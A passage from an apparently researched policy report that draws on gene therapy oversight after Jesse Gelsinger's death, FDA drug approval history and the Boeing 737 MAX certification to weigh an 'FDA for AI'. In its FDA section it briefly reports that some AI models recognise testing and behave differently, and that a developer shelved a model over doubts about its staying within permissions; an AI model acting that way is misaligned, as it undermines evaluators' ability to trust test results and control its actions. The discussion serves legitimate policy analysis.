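The FDA did not have all the information either. Earlier patients had liver damage serious enough to require a halt under the trial's own rules, and the researchers did not report it immediately. Monkeys given much larger doses of adenovirus vectors had developed liver failure and clotting problems, and some had died. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab* reports that on October 27, 1999, the FDA received the paperwork on two monkey deaths, nearly a year after the animal study ended and almost six weeks after Gelsinger's death. The researchers had also promised stricter eligibility rules but had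 not adopted them. On the day of the infusion, Gelsinger's liver function was too poor for him to qualify.

James Wilson, who led the university's gene therapy institute and sponsored the trial, had founded a company with rights to his discoveries. In 1995 a university conflict-of-interest committee discussed whether he could be objective, and a draft of its minutes included the question of how he and the university could avoid liability if a patient died. The committee limited his control over the company but let him keep his shares. The consent form mentioned his financial interest in one sentence but, according to the FDA, omitted the monkey deaths and the serious side effects in earlier volunteers.

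The evidence is mixed on whether the advisory committee would have saved Gelsinger if it had kept its approval role. The committee had approved the trial while it still had that role, and it is not clear that infusing the same dose into his bloodstream would have been safer. The objection to enrolling patients with mild disease would have kept him out if the committee had accepted it in 1995, but it did not. If the researchers had needed permission to change the route, though, the committee would have had a second chance to ask what had happened in the animals and the first patients. The most serious failure was that researchers did not report what they knew, so the committee could not discuss it in public review.

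That failure went well beyond one university. Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, reports that 691 volunteers in gene therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, and researchers had reported only 39 of the cases promptly as required. Many volunteers were already gravely ill, so gene therapy did not necessarily harm all 691. But without timely reports, NIH could not look for a pattern. The two agencies' rules made reporting needlessly difficult. NIH wanted researchers to report any serious event immediately, while the FDA wanted urgent reports from sponsors only if the event was unexpected and associated with the product. Some researchers also defeated the purpose of reporting to NIH by marking their reports confidential.

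### The response to the death

The FDA halted the trial at once, and in January 2000 it stopped all the institute's trials on patients. NIH could not have done either, but the day after it heard of the death, it alerted the advisory committee and local biosafety committees. It later asked about 70 researchers using similar methods for their safety data, and the committee discussed the results at an open meeting in December 1999. Gelsinger's father, Paul, had defended the doctors until he learned at the meeting that the treatment had never been shown to work in people. He then decided to sue. A confidential review might have found the same facts, but Paul would not have been able to attend it.

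A working group then considered whether to restore the committee's power to approve trials. In NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), it recommended the more limited rule that no patient should enter a trial until the committee had finished its review. Members of the committee said this mattered more to them than the power of approval. NIH had no legal authority to delay a trial, but its guidelines governed the local biosafety committees, which had to approve every trial under the guidelines. NIH changed the guidelines that year so that the local committees could not give final approval until the national committee had finished its review.

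The advisory committee could now delay a trial but not refuse it. The working group also wanted researchers who rejected its advice to explain why publicly. Denmark's parliament never had a similar duty to respond to Danish panels. In 2004 NIH and the FDA opened a public database of gene therapy trials, where researchers could also report harm.

### The dispute over double review

Critics of the double review said that it took time and money without making patients safer. The FDA by then employed specialists in gene therapy, and it asked for more detail than the committee did about manufacturing and animal tests. Local boards also checked each trial. The committee seemed to find less to discuss over time, as it publicly reviewed every trial in 1992 but chose only 37% for public review in 2002 and 20% in 2012.

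The best evidence on the other side comes from a study, described by the Institute of Medicine, of 53 public reviews between December 2000 and June 2004. Committee members most often questioned the choice of patients, particularly whether researchers should exclude people at higher risk. They also raised concerns about how quickly doses would increase and how researchers would measure safety. The Pennsylvania trial had gone wrong on these same subjects. In a separate review of a trial for Parkinson's disease, the committee also considered the brain surgery needed to deliver the new gene, and recommended operating on patients while they were awake.

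But the study did not record how serious the concerns were or include a comparison with trials of other new treatments. Reviewers who look for flaws in a trial design will usually find some. The study cannot show how many problems the FDA would have missed, and nobody has counted how many patients the second review protected.

The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) concluded that public review of individual trials no longer offered unique benefits except in special cases. It proposed reviewing a trial only if other bodies could not do so adequately and it met one of three conditions: the method was new in humans, the safety data came from an untested kind of animal or laboratory model, or some possible toxic effects were not widely known. Under this proposal, NIH's director could also pick trials that raised large social or ethical questions.

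NIH narrowed its reviews in 2016, and very few trials then qualified. NIH treated this as evidence that the reviews were no longer needed. One commenter on its plans objected that committee members might have chosen more trials if given the chance. This is a fair point, because the small number of trials that met the narrower criteria does not show that few deserved review. In April 2019, NIH ended the reviews and renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NIH, 2019). Its new task was to discuss emerging biotechnologies in general, which made it much more like an observatory.

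The critics were probably right about routine trials by then. Gene therapy had produced approved treatments, and a second panel checking familiar methods was a poor use of experts' time. The critics' case was weaker in 1997, when the field was new and researchers were failing to report harm. In 2019 NIH also stopped updating the public database, which the Institute of Medicine had wanted to keep, and pointed people to the less detailed general registry of clinical trials. The argument about duplication did not justify this change, because although the FDA duplicated much of the committee's checking, its confidential files could not replace a public record of what had gone wrong across many trials.

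## The US Food and Drug Administration and approval before sale

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that halted the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died, decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. A company must prove that a new drug is safe and works before the agency approves it for sale. None of the bodies described so far could keep a product off the market in a whole country. People who want the government to check frontier AI models before release often call for "an FDA for AI".

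### The elixir deaths

Until 1938, American companies could legally sell a drug without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as a tablet or powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

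Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, describes the search for the remaining elixir. The FDA heard about the deaths on October 14 and assigned almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists. They checked thousands of order slips, tracked down the company's 200 salesmen and found one bottle on a patient's grave. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to act.

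A bill to replace the old drug law had spent five years in Congress, according to FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history. The deaths led Congress to pass it, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, eight months after the FDA learned of the poisonings. The new law required companies to show the agency that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents*, a medical history of the episode, describes this as the point when the FDA shifted from mainly confiscating adulterated drugs to evaluating new ones.

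### Thalidomide

The 1938 law let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad widely prescribed for morning sickness. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it, according to FDA's *50 Years*. Kelsey found the safety data incomplete and refused to approve the drug, despite growing pressure from the company. In 1961 reports began to link thalidomide to severe birth defects. Thousands of women, mostly in Europe, had given birth to children with missing or shortened limbs.

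Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but some American patients took it because the company had given it to 1,200 doctors without the FDA's knowledge. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* counts 17 American babies with deformities tied to the drug.

Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on drug companies in 1959, mainly because he thought they overcharged patients and misled them with advertising. After the thalidomide scandal, he added safety provisions drafted by the FDA to his bill, which Congress passed unanimously in October 1962. The law required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to report serious side effects after approval. It also required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a company could start selling if the agency did not object.

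A requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. Congress used a safety disaster to pass a broader reform that Kefauver had already begun. In both 1938 and 1962, Congress could act within a year of the disaster because much of the drafting was already done. A failed bill can therefore help Congress respond faster later, though in both cases it acted only after people were harmed.

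### From first trial to pharmacy

A company starts by testing a drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before testing it on people, it must send the FDA its results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, explains that reviewers then have 30 days to put the trial on hold, for example because the volunteers would face unreasonable risk or because the plan leaves out too much about the risks. Reviewers rarely impose a hold. This review gives the agency control over the kind of early distribution that exposed American patients to thalidomide.

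Trials then usually go through three phases:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for side effects and signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works, and find rarer harms | 25–30% |

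On these figures, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases.

The company then applies for permission to sell the drug. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists at the agency examine the evidence, and inspectors may visit the factory. The agency either approves the drug for a stated use or sends a letter explaining what is missing. According to preliminary figures in FDA's *Performance Report to Congress, Prescription Drug User Fee Act, FY 2025*, the agency approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones from fiscal 2024 in the first round of review. After approval, the company must keep reporting serious side effects, and the agency can demand further studies or withdraw the drug.

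### Evidence that companies would not otherwise produce

*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) estimates that one large trial of the kind that decides an approval costs roughly $30 million to $150 million. Few companies would spend that much to test whether their product works if they could sell it without the test.

The 1962 law ordered the FDA to check the effectiveness of the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. Reviewers eventually judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Companies had sold some of these for decades without being required to find out whether they worked.

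The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, considers this shift in the burden of proof one of the agency's main lessons for AI. Its *What Does the FDA Do?* contrasts the shift with enforcement after the fact, which leaves the hardest work to people with few resources and often comes too late to repair the harm. Unlike the FDA, none of the deliberative bodies could make a company run a test. But the Gelsinger case showed that researchers can withhold bad news even from the FDA, so the agency still needs inspections and penalties.

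The agency must separately decide how much evidence to demand. For decades it generally asked for two successful trials. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, then head of its biologics centre, and Martin Makary, then its commissioner, announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would be the new default. They acknowledged the statistical case for two trials. A useless drug will look effective by chance in about 250 of every 10,000 single trials, but will pass two trials only about 6 times in 10,000.

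Suppose 1,000 drugs reach their final trials, a quarter of them work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If the agency requires one trial, it approves about 225 working drugs and 19 useless ones. If it requires two, it approves about 203 working drugs and, on average, less than one useless one. The second trial keeps out nearly all the useless drugs, but it also keeps out about 22 good ones and can delay approval by years.

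Prasad and Makary argued that researchers now understand much better how drugs work, so regulators should be able to catch many of those useless drugs using supporting evidence. They also rightly noted that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed the policy and announced it in a medical journal. An AI regulator would face the same trade-off with much less experience of which kinds of supporting evidence to trust.

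### Review times and user fees

The FDA was slow to approve drugs in the 1980s. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995) found that approved applications from 1987 took 33 months on average, and those from 1992 took 19. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for a promise to meet deadlines. The fees came late in this period, so they can explain only part of the drop in approval times.

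The agency now aims to decide on a new kind of drug within 12 months of receiving the application, or within 8 months for a priority drug, according to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* put the median time from submission to approval at 11.7 months in 2024. Thousands of staff left the agency in 2025, but it still approved 53 novel drugs that year. Only two took more than 12 months after the agency accepted the application, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. However, the losses may be starting to affect the agency's work. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in November that the shortage was affecting drug companies.

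Drug companies pay a fee of $4.6 million for an application with clinical data in fiscal 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress, Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments, FY 2025* shows that the agency spent $1.36 billion from fees and about $400 million from Congress on drug review in fiscal 2025, so companies paid for more than three-quarters of it.

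The application fees that companies pay the FDA could encourage regulatory capture, but this is less worrying because a company pays whether or not the agency approves its drug, and a formula in the law sets the total that the agency aims to collect. The review deadlines are a more serious concern. The agency works them out every five years in talks that include the industry, and the current programme expires in September 2027. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed their data. If they were right, the deadlines sped up the agency's work but made some of its decisions worse.

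### Errors in both directions

In 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. A trial the next year found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller, but the label carried no warning about this until 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The agency could not order a company to change a label or run a new study after a drug's approval until Congress gave it that power in 2007.

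The agency made the opposite error in early 2020. On February 4 it authorised a coronavirus test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but the CDC's kits failed in most of the public health laboratories that received them. University and hospital laboratories could have helped by using their own tests, but until February 29 the emergency rules required them to wait for the FDA to authorise those tests first. The United States spent more than three weeks with hardly any testing while the virus spread. Nobody knows how many deaths earlier testing would have prevented.

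That uncertainty is typical of delay. People harmed by an approved drug can be counted and can testify before Congress, whereas people who die waiting for a drug seldom know that it might have saved them. Officials therefore have more reason to fear a bad approval than a slow one. AIDS activists were an exception, and in 1988 they surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

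In 1992 the agency created accelerated approval, partly in response to AIDS. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on the strength of an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company later confirms that patients benefit. This worked well for HIV drugs, but the record for cancer drugs is weaker. In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown in 43% of these cases that the drug helped patients live longer or better, but the FDA had given full approval in 63%.

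Withdrawing such a drug can take years. In 2011 the agency gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. By 2019 a larger trial had found no benefit, but the agency did not withdraw its approval until 2023. The company wanted to keep selling the drug, and some doctors and patients still believed in it. Since December 2022 the agency has been able to require the confirmatory trial to start before approval, when the company has the strongest reason to cooperate.

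### Medical software that changes after approval

A pill keeps the same formula for decades, but a company that makes an AI program for reading brain scans may want to retrain it every few months. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models, notes that the FDA had authorised more than 800 AI medical devices by May 2024. The agency's list passed 1,200 in 2025. For most of these devices, the company had to show that its device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, rather than provide full proof of safety and effectiveness.

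Normally a company must file again before making a significant change. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can instead ask the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The current rules are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), guidance issued in August 2025. An earlier version had come out in December 2024. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should have three parts:

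- a description of the changes the company intends to make;
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them;
- an assessment of their likely effects.

For example, a company might plan to retrain its stroke-detection program on scans from new machines. In the plan, it would specify which scans to use for testing and how accurate the new version must be. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails, or if the company wants the program to look for tumours as well, the plan does not cover the change. The agency approves the test that each version must pass and gives up the chance to examine each version itself.

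This part of the FDA's system best suits fast-changing software, and an AI regulator could copy some of it. A developer could get advance permission for routine updates to a frontier model, on condition that certain dangerous abilities stay below an agreed level. But a stroke detector performs one task, so its maker knows which changes to expect. Developers often discover what a new frontier model can do only after training it, so a plan written beforehand would not cover a shift in its capabilities.

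The equivalence route has a similar problem. A regulator could ask whether a new model is much more dangerous than the last one it approved, which would be easier to judge than whether the model is safe. After ten small increases, however, the newest model might be far more dangerous than the first, even though each comparison looked acceptable.

### The case for an "FDA for AI"

The idea gained attention in May 2023, when the scientist Gary Marcus recommended an FDA-like regime to a Senate committee. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency to license the most capable models. Supporters argued that voluntary promises were not enough. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* said that companies had already broken some, and quoted Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as saying "we cannot rely on the goodwill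 of AI companies".

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) based its proposals for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, more on the agency's regulation of high-risk medical devices than on its regulation of drugs. It recommended oversight at each stage of the supply chain, from the developer to the business that uses the model. Devices are the better comparison because they already include software, and because a device's safety depends partly on how a hospital installs and uses it.

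*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defined approval regulation more strictly, as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. A law that makes companies test their models and publish the scores does not meet this definition, because no official can refuse approval. Nor does a licence that a company gets just by filling in forms. Carpenter and Ezell thought that copying the FDA's system directly would suit AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because nobody can yet meaningfully estimate the probability of many of the harms.

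The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) also focuses more on particular lessons than on copying the agency. One lesson, set out in the institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model*, is that regulators should judge whether a product works at the same time as whether it is safe. AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected whether products work. Judging both together makes good sense for a program that screens job applicants, since a program that picks badly has no benefit to set against its harms. The lesson is harder to apply to a frontier model. The FDA can accept severe side effects in a cancer drug because the same patients stand to gain, whereas a model's benefits go to millions of users and its worst harms could fall on people who never used it.

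By late 2026, new supporters of an FDA-style approval system for AI included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported Hinton as saying that developers of a new drug must first convince the FDA, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least as much. The article also reported that OpenAI had just shelved its latest model because tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. That decision shows that testing before release can lead a developer to hold back a model, but OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and could have released the model anyway.

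### What would a model have to prove?

Before a drug trial starts, the company and the agency usually agree on an endpoint, a measurable outcome such as survival or blood pressure. Frontier models have no agreed endpoint. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reported on a later study in which the institute reviewed research and interviewed experts, including model developers. The study found that tests of foundation models are useful but cannot establish the safety of the products built on them. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that "proven safe" has no clear meaning for such a model. Even supporters of strict regulation accept part of this argument. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says that AI has no common scale for when a model becomes dangerous, whereas nuclear facilities have hazard categories with safeguards for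 each.

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, not whether the drug is safe in general. An AI regulator could likewise start with a few specific dangers, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. The framework would give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have its own safeguards, much like the P1 to P4 laboratories in the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA. The deadline is ambitious, but rough levels would be better than none.

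Rare failures are a harder problem. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a side effect, statisticians can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000. That is good enough for many drugs, but a model that answers 100 million requests a day would fail dangerously 100 times a day even at a rate of one in a million. Testers can cheaply run millions of requests, which no drug trial can match, but attackers look for the requests that cause failures and share them. Unlike drugs, some models also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a clean result may be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

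### Danger before release

An unsold drug can harm only the people in its trials, but a check at the point of sale comes too late for some of the risks from a frontier model. Before the developer sells access, thieves may steal the weights, or the developer may use the model internally to write code and build the next model.

*Certified Safe* addresses this by requiring the largest projects to get approval twice, before large-scale training and before deployment. The first approval resembles the FDA's permission to begin human trials, so the analogy is stronger here than critics often assume. But a drug company has animal results before its first human trial, while an AI developer that has not yet trained its model has only its plans, its safeguards and what it knows about earlier models.

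A third check could come between those two, when a developer wants to use a finished model for its own research. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) discussed requiring laboratories to evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors. Lorica, who is sceptical of new AI regulation, thought this more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, but asked who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. The FDA could do both for drugs because Congress gave it the job and it had decades to build expertise. Whoever took on the job for AI would have to start with provisional criteria and expect to revise them.

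### Copies and general use

The FDA's inspectors could recover 234 gallons of elixir because each bottle was in one place. Nobody can recall published model weights, and users can retrain their copies to remove safeguards. This makes a check before release more valuable, but it also limits what one country can do. Customs officers can stop an unapproved foreign drug at the border far more easily than they can stop people from downloading a foreign model. Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons* noted that *Safe before sale* did not address global governance. An American approval system would still cover companies under American law and would be most useful while they remained ahead of everyone else.

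A drug also has a limited set of uses, even though doctors may prescribe it for conditions the agency never reviewed. A frontier model has many more uses, such as writing a poem, diagnosing a rash or looking for a way into a bank's computers. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* therefore concludes that FDA-style review works best for particular applications. For the underlying model, it says that probably no one could list the possible harms in advance, and suggests looking at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole financial system.

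This is persuasive for harms that arise in a particular setting, and the FDA already reviews AI in medicine this way. It is less convincing for hacking or weapons, because an attacker can use the underlying model directly, and no application maker will apply for approval. A regulator concerned with those dangers has to examine the model itself and then decide what counts as a new product. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the surrounding software preserved more of its reasoning, so an approval that covered only the weights would have missed a large difference in ability.

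### Speed, politics and free speech

Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Delay is a reasonable worry, because at the 2026 pace the length of task that AI agents can finish would grow more than ninefold during a typical 11.7-month drug review. But most drug development time is spent observing patients, while many tests of a model take days or weeks, so the FDA's 30-day limit for blocking a human trial is a better template than the 12-month review. The FDA has also been much faster when the evidence was ready. In December 2020, it authorised the first coronavirus vaccine three weeks after the application.

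*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also argues that a government veto over the release of AI models would resemble an unconstitutional prior restraint, because the models produce speech. It argues instead for voluntary testing, shared information and early access for people who defend computer networks. The constitutional objection would be strong against an agency that refused models because of the opinions they expressed. A rule that covered only help with weapons or hacking would probably stand a better chance in court, though a judge could still find it too broad.

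Other critics worry about who would control the agency. Gadinis (2026) argued in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits more than they need a regulator controlled by the White House. In September, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could hire faster and pay better than an agency, but the companies it tested would have more influence over its rules. Some members of Congress prefer government approval and have introduced bills to require it.

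The FDA's situation gives the critics some support. In December 2026 it was again under an acting commissioner, and some analysts expected it to have no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Yet its reviewers had met nearly all their deadlines through the upheaval of 2025. They had a clear legal standard to apply, steady income from fees and long experience of judging drug trials. A new AI agency would face the same political pressure before it had any of these.

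## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to carry passengers in the United States. Like the FDA, it must approve a product before a company can sell it. FDA staff judge the evidence from drug trials themselves, but the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do much of the judging on its behalf. This practice, known as delegation, came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

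### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

An airliner design needs a type certificate, and each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer writes plans for showing that each system meets the safety rules, then runs the tests and analyses. The FAA, or someone acting for it, decides whether the results show that the system complies. If a feature is new or unusual, FAA specialists can write an "issue paper" that singles it out for closer study.

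A company that modifies an existing aircraft can apply to amend the old certificate, and the FAA then concentrates on the changes. Boeing did this with the MAX, the latest version of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967.

The fullest account of how delegation worked at Boeing is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation. The FAA has delegated checks to manufacturers for more than 50 years because their engineers know their products best and the agency has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner. Regulators in other countries delegate too. In principle, company representatives handle familiar, low-risk items while FAA engineers concentrate on anything new or critical to safety. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved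 about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as its representatives, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme that began in 2005, it authorises a whole company, which chooses and manages its own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. The representatives dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers. This saved the FAA time but made it harder for engineers to raise doubts with the agency.

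### Software that could push the nose down

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled close to a stall, the point at which the wings stop producing enough lift. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted without any command from the pilots and relied on one of the two sensors that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air.

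At first MCAS could act only at high speed, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the plane also handled poorly when close to a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could also act repeatedly, so the movements added up. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed.

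Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an air force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 on order, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They wrote in their minutes that emphasising a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative acting for the FAA approved the plan.

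On March 30, 2016, the day managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave the system out of the flight manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign, and a jury later acquitted him of fraud. Boeing says that it repeatedly told the FAA about the expanded system and that FAA staff saw it in flight tests. That may be true, but the information went to separate groups in fragments. An international team of regulators, reviewing the certification at the FAA's request, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or some of the safety documents.

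Meanwhile the FAA increased the share of certification plans it delegated to Boeing, from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. FAA engineers had kept approval of one of the main safety analyses covering MCAS, but in December 2016 the agency let Boeing approve it. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a second analysis because it needed corrections, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the MAX that March. FAA specialists had written 88 issue papers on the aircraft, none specifically about MCAS.

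Boeing employees had noticed the danger. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four representatives knew about this test, but none reported it to the FAA, because no rule required them to. In 2015 a representative asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. The next year, colleagues dismissed a representative's concerns about repeated activation. The argument that company engineers know more was therefore correct, but what they knew did not reach the FAA.

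### Two crashes and a risk estimate

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the plane's nose down more than 20 times. Boeing had not told airline pilots that the system existed. On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to deal with a stabiliser that moves on its own. Officials had mentioned MCAS in a draft of the directive but deleted the reference.

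In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that leaving the software unfixed would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over 30 years, in a fleet they expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix, which it expected by July 2019.

Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash for every 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, with roughly 400 aircraft in service for the seven months until the fix, the chance of another crash was 2 or 3%. That is high for an airliner, but an official could have seen it as tolerable for a short time, which helps explain the decision.

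The estimate also assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. If the true figure had been 90, the chance of a crash before July would have been more than one in five. The simulator result was a reason to doubt the assumption, but Boeing had not shared it. The FAA's head of aviation safety told the committee that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. Even so, HSToday reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general later found the FAA's steps after the crashes to be in line with its risk assessment process, which would mean that the process itself allowed too much risk.

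On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A false sensor reading had again activated MCAS.

### Who grounded the MAX, and when

China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX on March 11, the day after the second crash. Its regulator pointed out that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after takeoff. The European Union's aviation agency followed on March 12. The FAA initially said it lacked the data to justify a grounding. It grounded the MAX on March 13, a few hours after Canada did, once new evidence showed similarities between the two flights.

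China and Europe made the better decision with the evidence they had. Two crashes of a new model within five months were very unlikely to be a coincidence, and a few days of cancelled flights would have done little harm compared with a third crash. But no MAX crashed in the two days between China's grounding and that of the United States. It mattered far more that no major regulator grounded the aircraft in the 132 days between the two crashes.

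The grounding shows how fast an emergency power can work. The FAA needed no new rule and did not have to prove that the design broke an existing one. Its own review after the first crash had found no violation. The grounding order took effect at once, and airlines could easily obey it because they knew where every aircraft was. But the FAA was slow to decide to use the power. Before certification, Boeing had to show that the MAX was safe, but afterwards FAA officials behaved as if they had to show that it was dangerous. Once the aircraft was grounded, Boeing again had to show that it was safe, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

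### Was delegation to blame?

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed excessive delegation, along with Boeing's secrecy and production pressure, and called the result regulatory capture. The international review team gave the most specific support for this view. It thought FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have required an issue paper, and that the paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. Boeing's previous new airliner, the 787, was also certified under the newer form of delegation, and regulators grounded it in 2013 after battery fires.

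Defenders of delegation point to aviation's safety record. Deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95% over two decades, and American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 while operating more than 10 million flights a year. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system, including delegation, was effective. The FAA could hardly have hired enough engineers to replace Boeing's 1,500 representatives, and many qualified candidates would have come from Boeing.

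This record is good evidence that flying can be very safe under delegation. It is weaker evidence for the newer form of delegation, because many of the aircraft in service were approved before that programme began. The record also covers only American airlines, so it excludes both MAX crashes, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. And flying became safer for many other reasons, including better pilot training and cockpit warnings.

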